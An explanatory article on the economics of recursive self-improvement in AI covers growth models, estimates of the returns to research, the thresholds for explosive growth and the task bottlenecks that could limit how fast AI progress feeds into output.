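# The economic effects of fast recursive self-improvement in AI, and the indicators that would reveal them early

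## What is recursive self-improvement, and how do economists model growth?

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which can then contribute more to the next round of research. If the effect is strong enough, AI capabilities could improve at an increasing pace without more researchers or computers. Economists have begun to study how this would affect growth, wages and the returns on capital, using models they first built to explain much slower technical progress.

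The statistician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, and he expected such machines to design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1962) had already imagined some economic effects, including medicine making giant strides every month and unemployment caused by highly efficient robots.

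Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than its designer, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine. Good needed a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis" in 2010, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection in economic terms. An explosion need not follow if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or if research runs short of something that smarter machines cannot supply.

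### What people mean by the term

Present users of the phrase do not agree on what it covers. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found three meanings in circulation:

- any feedback at all from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models;
- feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential;
- AI that carries on its own development with no human help.

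In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use computers to design computers, and arguably most technologies improve themselves in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the strictest definition, reserving the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. The company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet", although its Claude models were by then writing more than 80 per cent of the code it merged. People who agree about what is happening inside an AI company can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, because they define it differently.

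For an economist neither extreme is much use. Feedback that exists but is weak changes little. Full autonomy sounds decisive, but AI could do all of the research while progress slowed down, if ideas were getting harder to find quickly enough. AI progress could also speed up a great deal with people still choosing the experiments. What matters for growth is how strong the feedback is, and it is easiest to ask about that if "recursive self-improvement" keeps its broad sense and the strong cases get names of their own. Cunningham and colleagues supply two:

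- **Self-sustaining acceleration** is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.
- **An intelligence explosion** is the extreme case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

If capabilities take twelve months to double, then six, then three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real system would reach infinity. A model that produces this result contains nothing to stop the process, so something outside the model would have to. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition and can be temporary. The feedback may be strong enough this year but too weak three years later, once research runs short of data or experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

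Recursive self-improvement could be slow or fast. An acceleration spread over fifty years would leave time to retrain workers, build power stations and detect the change in economic statistics. "Fast" self-improvement means years' worth of AI progress arriving within months. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the terminology since Good, quotes Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 version: "multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year".

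The same survey shows little agreement about what would count as fast economic growth. William Nordhaus drew the line at 20 per cent a year and Tom Davidson at 30 per cent, while Robin Hanson thought that a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years might come to double in a month or less. (At 2 per cent a year, a quantity doubles in 35 years; at 30 per cent, in under three.) "Explosive growth" is more useful as a name for growth in output whose rate keeps rising than for growth above some threshold. Steady exponential growth is not explosive in this sense, however fast it is. Fast progress in AI also need not mean fast growth in output, because the abilities useful for AI research ("narrow" capabilities) may improve faster than those useful across the economy ("broad" ones).

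### Output, inputs and elasticities

Economists start from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The commonest version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: whatever makes the same capital and labour yield more. Economists cannot observe it directly. They measure the growth of output, subtract the part that more capital and more or better-educated labour can explain, and call the remainder TFP growth.

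That remainder, TFP, accounted for 2.0 percentage points of the 2.5 per cent annual growth in US business output per hour between 1948 and 2013, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. TFP is a rough proxy for technical progress because it also reflects how well an economy uses its resources, including people's talents. For example, the share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 per cent in 1960 to 62 per cent in 2008. Jones cites an estimate that the better use of talent behind such changes explains 15 to 20 per cent of the growth in output per worker over that period.

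Each exponent in the formula is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If α is one third, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.33 per cent, and doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

In a competitive economy, these exponents equal the capital share and the labour share, the parts of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Jones reports an average US labour share of 65.8 per cent between 1948 and 2000, which is the source of the customary "one third, two thirds" split.

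### Tasks, complements and substitutes

Dividing production into tasks shows what automation does more clearly than treating capital as a single quantity. Joseph Zeira introduced this approach in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). People do a task until someone finds out how to automate it, after which a machine can do it. In Zeira's version, α is the importance of the tasks that machines have taken over.

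Much then depends on whether the tasks, as inputs to production, are substitutes or complements. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as a delivery van can replace a horse and cart, and complements if production needs both, so that the scarcer one limits output. If a job takes five hours of computing followed by five hours of human checking, doubling the computer's speed cuts the total from ten hours to seven and a half. Even an infinitely fast computer would only cut it to five. The checking is a weak link, or bottleneck, meaning a task that stays slow and limits the gains from improving the others.

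Most cases lie between the van and the checking. Economists measure where a case falls using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are called (gross) substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, draw on the empirical literature to put the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy at no greater than one.

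### Research as an input

The production function takes A as given. To explain where it comes from, economists write a second production function, whose output is new ideas. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the versions then in use could not be right. They implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and the industrial countries had not done so. His replacement can be written as

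new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is now the number of researchers, A the stock of existing ideas, and λ the extra output from adding researchers in the same year. The important number is β. If it is positive, research has diminishing returns: each further proportional improvement takes more effort than the last.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, L^λ / A^β. If λ and β are both one and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate halves each time the stock of ideas doubles. To keep growth at 2 per cent a year, the number of researchers has to rise by 2 per cent a year indefinitely. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on factors such as population growth rather than on how good research policy is. If β is negative, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate. With β at minus one, each doubling of ideas doubles the growth rate, which produces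 the series of twelve, six and three months described above.

Outside AI, most of the evidence on the sign of β suggests that ideas get harder to find as more are discovered. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose steeply across industries, products and firms while its productivity fell. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

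Cunningham and colleagues apply this growth model to AI, using A for algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train an AI model to a given level of capability. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well had fallen by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. They then extend the growth model so that AI does research alongside people. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find further improvements to the algorithms. Existing ideas therefore help produce new ones in a second way, which could offset the diminishing returns if the effect were strong enough.

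### The regularities

Above all, growth models need to match the growth of American income per person, which has averaged about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In 2009 prices, income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth was faster in some periods than in others (2.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.8 per cent from 1973 to 1995). Income fell by nearly a fifth in four years of the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak.

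Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that these inventions may all have been needed just to keep growth at 2 per cent. This interpretation fits well with the model of research with diminishing returns, since the share of the population working in research was rising for much of the period.

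The economist Nicholas Kaldor listed other regularities in 1957. A Federal Reserve summary gives them as roughly constant shares of income for labour and capital, a constant ratio of capital to output, a constant rate of return on investment, and a growing real wage. The constant return follows from the first two. If capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, its return is about 11 per cent a year before depreciation. A constant labour share also means that average pay rises in step with output per worker.

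The list has aged reasonably well, with one exception: by 2012 the US labour share was down to 61.3 per cent, and Jones could not tell whether the fall was temporary. The steadiness of growth is itself recent. His figures for income per person in Western Europe and the United States, which rest on Angus Maddison's historical estimates, look like this:

| Period | Average growth, per cent a year |
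|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 |

Growth rates have changed by a factor of ten once since the Middle Ages, so it is hard to treat 2 per cent as fixed. But this history is not evidence that AI will change the rate again. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it down.

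Automation makes the steadiness more puzzling, because in Zeira's model handing more tasks to machines should raise both the growth rate and the capital share. If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person grows by 1.5 per cent when the capital share, α, is one third and by 3 per cent when it is two thirds. Two centuries of automation did not have these effects. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues show that complements can also explain the steadiness. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. In one of their simulations, machines end up doing nearly everything, but labour still earns about two thirds of income.

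Both explanations, like Trammell and Korinek's account of why growth has been steady, require people to remain necessary for something. In their account, an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so labour is the scarce input and the most profitable inventions are those that make workers more productive. If workers were no longer needed, this mechanism would no longer keep the shares stable. The measured elasticities have the same weakness, because economists estimated the substitutability of capital and labour from machines that could do only some tasks, and the returns to research from laboratories staffed by people. Economists can calculate what would happen if machines did all the work, but they have no data from such an economy to put into the formulas.

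## When would self-improving AI make the whole economy's growth accelerate?

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down as AI improves depends mostly on one number. Let S be the level of AI software, and suppose for now that the effort going into research is fixed. Jones's formula for new ideas then reduces to

improvement per year = S^(1−β)

apart from a constant that sets the units. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the following ones depend on β like this:

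| β | Successive doublings, in months | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 ... | Fades towards zero |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 ... | Stays exponential |
| −0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 ... | Explodes, reaching infinity after 41 months |

With a positive β, software has no ceiling and goes on improving forever, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.

Each machine is better than its designer in every row of the table, as Good expected, but an intelligence explosion needs the bottom row.

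Good could reply that research effort would not stay fixed, since the machines would be doing the research. This helps his case. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S. Jones's formula raises effort to the power λ, which is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The improvement per year becomes S^(1+λ−β), and β − λ replaces β in the table. Growth now explodes if λ is greater than β, which means that the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

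Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the strength of this effect the "returns to research effort", or r. In the formula above, r is λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of research supplies enough AI researchers for the next only if r is at least 1. If r is 2, one doubling makes software four times as efficient, which supplies more than enough. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 41 per cent more efficient, which supplies too few.

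So r has to be estimated from data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024). All of these estimates are based on comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

| Estimate by | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
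| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above one, but only one of the four ranges excludes values below one. Chan and colleagues use a central range of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

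These numbers come from years when human researchers had more computing power every year, so they are at best a rough guide to what AI systems doing the research would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill have themselves pointed out problems with both the data and the models, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). The same paper cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument that automating AI research alone would probably not accelerate AI progress at all.

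### From AI research to output

An explosion in S would happen inside AI companies. For the whole economy's growth to accelerate, better software has to raise output in the rest of the economy too. Aghion and colleagues gave this question its first full economic treatment in October 2017, using one production function for goods and another for ideas. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

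Suppose first that machines do every task in the production of goods. Output is then A × K, technology times capital, and labour no longer limits it. If an economy invests a fifth of its output and its machines produce a third of their value each year, its stock of machines grows by 6.7 per cent a year, before wear and tear. If technology doubles, the stock grows by 13 per cent a year. Steady technical progress therefore makes the growth rate rise steadily, which is a Type I explosion.

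Suppose people still make the goods but AI does all the research. Better ideas raise output, and higher output allows more research machines, which produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that this leads to a Type II explosion if β is below one, which is the condition λ > β with λ set to one. In their model, automating research is therefore more explosive than automating production.

Full automation may not be necessary. If tasks are complements, the ones that still need people hold growth down. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, a Type II explosion can happen with AI doing half the tasks in production and half in research, as long as β is small enough. Jones notes on his own copy of the paper that a step in the published proof was wrong, and Trammell has since supplied a correct proof.

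Aghion and colleagues also considered an AI that improves only its own thinking. They split tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumed that productivity in the cognitive tasks explodes. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output could be modest, because even unlimited thinking cannot replace physical work. Growth would then explode only if the AI could also invent ways to make physical work vastly more productive.

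They were not sure that it could. Research may get harder because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person would then have an advantage. Or research may get harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, which they compare to a fishing pond where a better fisherman does not add more fish. The historical evidence on β does not distinguish very well between these two explanations, which have quite different implications for AI.

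### Two feedback loops

A single β for all research hides large differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model software, hardware and general research separately, and connect them through two loops:

- In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in the others. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, some of whom work on better chips, which can run more researchers again.
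- In the economic feedback loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines. These do more research and produce more goods.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. With the numbers that Davidson and colleagues put in, this happens when

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does, from zero to one: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_A in general research, and f_Y in the production of goods and services.

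To see why the condition is a sum, suppose the amount of work the economy's machines can do rises by 1 per cent. If AI does a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, the effort going into that research rises by 0.1 per cent. Returns in hardware are about five, so chips eventually become 0.5 per cent better, which adds 0.5 per cent to the work machines can do. The other fields contribute in the same way. The term f_Y is the direct effect of more machine work on output, which pays for more machines. If the contributions add up to more than the original 1 per cent, each round is larger than the one before.

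Hardware has by far the largest weight because each doubling of research effort on chips brought a very high return. This was true even though chip research got harder, which is why Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chips went through roughly twenty doublings over the same decades. Trammell and Korinek get the same ratio, five chip doublings per doubling of researchers, from the data of Bloom and colleagues.

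The thresholds are surprisingly low. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.53 times that share, so just over 13 per cent is enough. If AI does no general research or production, it must do 17 per cent of software and hardware research. If it does only hardware research, it must do a little over 20 per cent of it. Automating general research alone would never be enough, because its contribution to the sum cannot exceed 0.53.

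If AI did all software research but no other work were automated, the sum would be exactly one, the boundary between exponential and explosive growth. A slightly higher return in software, or a little automation anywhere else, would make growth explosive. With a slightly lower return, growth would fade.

Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If f_S were 26 per cent across the whole industry, AI would also need to do about 15 per cent of hardware research to reach the model's threshold. But the figure comes from one company, and work that still needs some supervision does not match the model's f. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer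 systems were probably approaching it.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a path over time in which AI does all of the software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. Output goes to infinity in about six years. The sum in this case is 1.33, which is 0.33 above the threshold, and automating 5 per cent of hardware research contributes 0.25 of that excess. With no hardware automation the sum would be only 1.08, so it is a little misleading to treat this as a simulation of automating software research alone.

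The result is also sensitive to the weight on software, one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. If nothing else changes, the sum falls below one when returns in software are under about 0.67, and two of the four ranges in the table above go lower than that.

The simulated date of the explosion is less certain than the condition for it. The simulated economy invests an unrealistically high share of its output in new machines, and with less investment the explosion would come later. An alternative calibration in the paper's appendix also gives a slower path. The baseline also has no bottlenecks, so the tasks that AI cannot do never hold up the ones it can. Davidson and colleagues find that adding bottlenecks does not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but how fast it would do so is also uncertain. Despite these doubts, small amounts of automation outside software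 could matter a great deal, especially in chip research.

### Production or research?

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production can transform growth without any automation of research, while automating research may not transform it. Much of the discussion of recursive self-improvement assumes nearly the reverse, that an economic acceleration would have to start with AI research. Korinek also co-wrote the Davidson paper, and the two papers' results are easier to reconcile than they look.

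Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy where machines can replace workers in every productive task. Output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where A is, in effect, the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of workers. People still add to output but no longer limit it, because machines can make more machines. Even if technology stopped improving, output would grow exponentially, and quickly if A is high. If A also rises, growth is explosive. The stock of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

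Rising wages would eventually make it profitable to build machines that do all work, as long as such machines could be built at some cost. This scenario therefore doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in robotics, and it doesn't involve AI researchers.

Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to doubt that natural resources would run short: resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, a share that is not rising noticeably, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If resources are fixed and do hold growth back somewhat, they calculate that long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by one minus the capital share. If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and automation raises the capital share from a third to 95 per cent, output growth rises from 1.5 to 20 per cent a year. This growth is exponential rather than explosive,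 but output would double in under four years instead of 47.

Growth accelerates less if AI does the research but people still do the production. Whether it explodes depends again on λ/β, now measured for research across the whole economy. The estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of about one third, which is far too low even to keep growth exponential with a constant population. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating all research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

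Explosive growth becomes somewhat easier to reach if capital can replace labour in production a little more readily. With an elasticity of substitution of one, growth explodes if λ/β plus the capital share is greater than one. (Trammell and Korinek describe a version of the Davidson model as a generalisation of this condition.) Today's capital share of about a third brings the sum to two thirds. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that estimates of the returns to research have been too low because the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded. AI would not have this problem, since a company can run many copies of its best model. They estimate λ/β at three fifths, which brings the sum to 0.93, just below one.

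Research automation could nonetheless cause a large temporary boom. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Diminishing returns would eventually end the boom, but it might last long enough for the virtual researchers to invent machines that can automate production. The acceleration would then become permanent. Trammell and Korinek think this is the most likely way for automated research to transform growth.

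The one-third figure is an average over fields as different as farming and chip design. If research needed only computing power, only the returns in hardware and software would matter, and growth could easily be explosive. The main difference from Davidson and colleagues is that their condition gives those two fields weights of their own. The disagreement is therefore about what automated research would need. If it also needs things that grow only with the economy, such as data from factories, hospitals and customers, then the growth of the rest of the economy would limit the progress of even a huge number of virtual researchers.

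Trammell and Korinek mention two further reasons why faster research might not mean much faster growth. Some discoveries need experiments in sequence, and extra researchers cannot run the second experiment before the first has finished. Research may also become too unprofitable. A company that develops a better process earns money from it only until someone else develops a still better one. If that took a week instead of ten years, few companies would pay for the research. Neither point rules out an explosion, but the formulas with λ and β omit both.

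### More AI researchers or better ones

The growth law has another weakness, which affects the software term in the Davidson condition. It assumes that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This standard assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, and it is equally hard to believe that a million copies of a mediocre AI model would.

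Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Suppose that efficiency rises with the level of technology A as A^η, that the share of tasks only people can do falls as A^(−μ), and that σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be complements. With fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, AI progress explodes only if

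λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first is the old condition on r, applied to efficiency, and the second is new. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. If AI gets more efficient but takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks left to people limit growth. If it takes over new tasks without getting more efficient, the same computers are spread over more work and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

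This makes an explosion easier in one respect. Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI does all of the software research, but in Tadepalli's model progress can explode even though AI never does all of it, as long as the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. At Tadepalli's central σ value of 0.61, each halving of that share raises the limit on how much research can get done almost sixfold.

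Recent data suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back acceleration. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, using the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. The return on efficiency is only 1.07. The computing power needed for a given result has fallen by about 60 per cent a year, which amounts to a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that return, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

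This is very close to the weight of one in the Davidson condition, so both calculations put software research near the threshold. The uncertainty is large in both directions. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, and an explosion followed in 49 per cent of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent of draws. Rapid gains in what AI can do, which get most of the public attention, are little evidence of whether this second requirement holds. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their test for self-sustaining acceleration.

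### The time each round takes

All the infinities so far come from equations in which better AI starts improving its successor instantly. In practice, a person or AI system first has to think of an improvement, test it, perhaps train a new model, and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time these steps take the generation time and shows that it changes the condition for a singularity.

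Suppose each round takes three months and squares AI capability, measured on some scale. Starting from 2, capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. The growth rate rises rapidly, but capability is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds fit into any period. However large the gains are, a singularity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

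A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had this feature. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series ends after four years. In practice, chip factories and training runs would stop the doubling times from shrinking indefinitely. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

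Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the normal case, although economists' models had made it look unusual. On this view, progress would most likely accelerate while AI shortens each round of improvement, continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off. Whether there is a singularity matters less for the economy than it might seem, because growth rates that rise for several years would be extraordinary either way. But Ord's conclusion does mean that the six years in the Davidson simulation cannot be a forecast of when anything becomes infinite.

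Generation times also differ greatly between the loops. A company can use improved software almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Ord notes that some advances in chipmaking, such as a successor to printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, could take decades. Hardware research has the largest weight in the condition for explosive growth but belongs to one of the slowest loops, so an economy could meet the condition years before its growth rate rose much.

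## What could keep faster AI research from speeding up the rest of the economy?

Slow hardware is one reason faster AI research might take years to affect output. A more general reason is that most production needs many different tasks, and better AI may speed up only some of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) quantifies this idea using a model in which tasks are complements, so the scarce ones limit how fast the whole economy grows.

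### What unlimited software is worth

Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy like a job that needs both computing and human checking, where even an infinitely fast computer saves only the computing time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one half, their production function becomes

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

where Y is total output, Y₁ is the output of software tasks, Y₂ is the output of all other tasks, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. Each term on the right works like the hours that a job spends on one step. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the share of income that those tasks earn.

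Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. If AI made it unlimited, the first term would fall to zero, and the sum would shrink to 98 per cent of its former size. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. In general, unlimited output from tasks with a share s of income multiplies GDP by

1/(1 − s)

If the tasks earn half of all income, output doubles, but the gain happens only once. A doubling spread over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its old rate.

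The simple formula holds only when σ is one half. For other values the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), and the answer changes a great deal:

| σ | Software (2% of income) | Half of all labour (33%) | Half of the economy (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +240% | +700% |

At a σ of one or more, no task is essential and the gain is infinite.

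Jones and Tonetti lowered their σ during 2026. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), their slides from January, used 0.5. The draft of 29 March uses 0.3, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a newer draft with 0.2. By their current numbers, the well-known software example therefore overstates the gain. At 0.2, unlimited output from half of the economy raises GDP by only 19 per cent, a figure Conversable Economist quotes from Jones's summer 2026 article.

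The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. σ should be lower than these estimates, because firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The history of computers also suggests a low σ. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Falling prices outweighed rising quantities, as one would expect of complements. These figures were published in 2024, before much of the current spending on AI.

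### Where past growth came from

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine improves much faster than a worker does.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. In American private business, the estimated automated share of tasks rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Combined with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity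 at theirs.

They then calculated that at least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task that people were still doing in 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, so making them cheaper still would have achieved very little.

That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show much of an advantage. The result also depends on the choice of σ. The lost growth is at least 57 per cent when σ is 0.1, and it rises to 134 per cent when σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

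### The projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which output funds research and research improves machines. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep improving as fast as they have across the whole private business sector. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

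The results have changed between versions, as the March draft warns they may. In the scenario based on history, output in 2060 was 19 per cent above its old trend in the January slides and is 13 per cent above it in the March draft. Slides that Jones presented in May show annual growth in this scenario rising from 2 per cent to 3 per cent over many decades. In the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", annual growth approached 10 per cent by 2040 in the March version. It reaches 13 per cent in the May slides, and Bayesian Investor gives the date for that as 2040.

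In the March version of the fast scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti describe even this as a slow explosion, because the feedback takes some 40 years to remove the weak links even though it is about twice as strong as an explosion requires.

The historical scenario also implies much faster growth in the long run than it shows by 2075. In the March draft, its feedback has a strength of 0.95, just below the value of one at which growth explodes. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, this implies long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 per cent in 2075. A strength of 0.90 would imply long-run growth of 9 per cent.

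In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the very long run depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, it eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the historical scenario, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so growth statistics from the next few decades could not show whether a permanent bottleneck exists.

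### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Any calculation that assumes a fixed group of automated tasks yields only a one-off gain. Growth continues only if the group keeps expanding, and Jones and Tonetti themselves attribute most growth since 1950 to this expansion. Davidson and colleagues make the same point in defence of explosive growth, arguing that automation removes bottlenecks as they form if it spreads fast enough.

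The weak-link model can be used to estimate how much output grows as automation spreads. Suppose machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, so that twice as many people can work on each remaining task. Output more than doubles, because production also has fewer bottlenecks. If machines are plentiful enough to keep the capital share constant, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. That factor is about 2.7 when σ is 0.3. Going from 80 to 90 per cent automation therefore raises output by the same factor as going from 90 to 95 per cent, or from 95 to 97.5.

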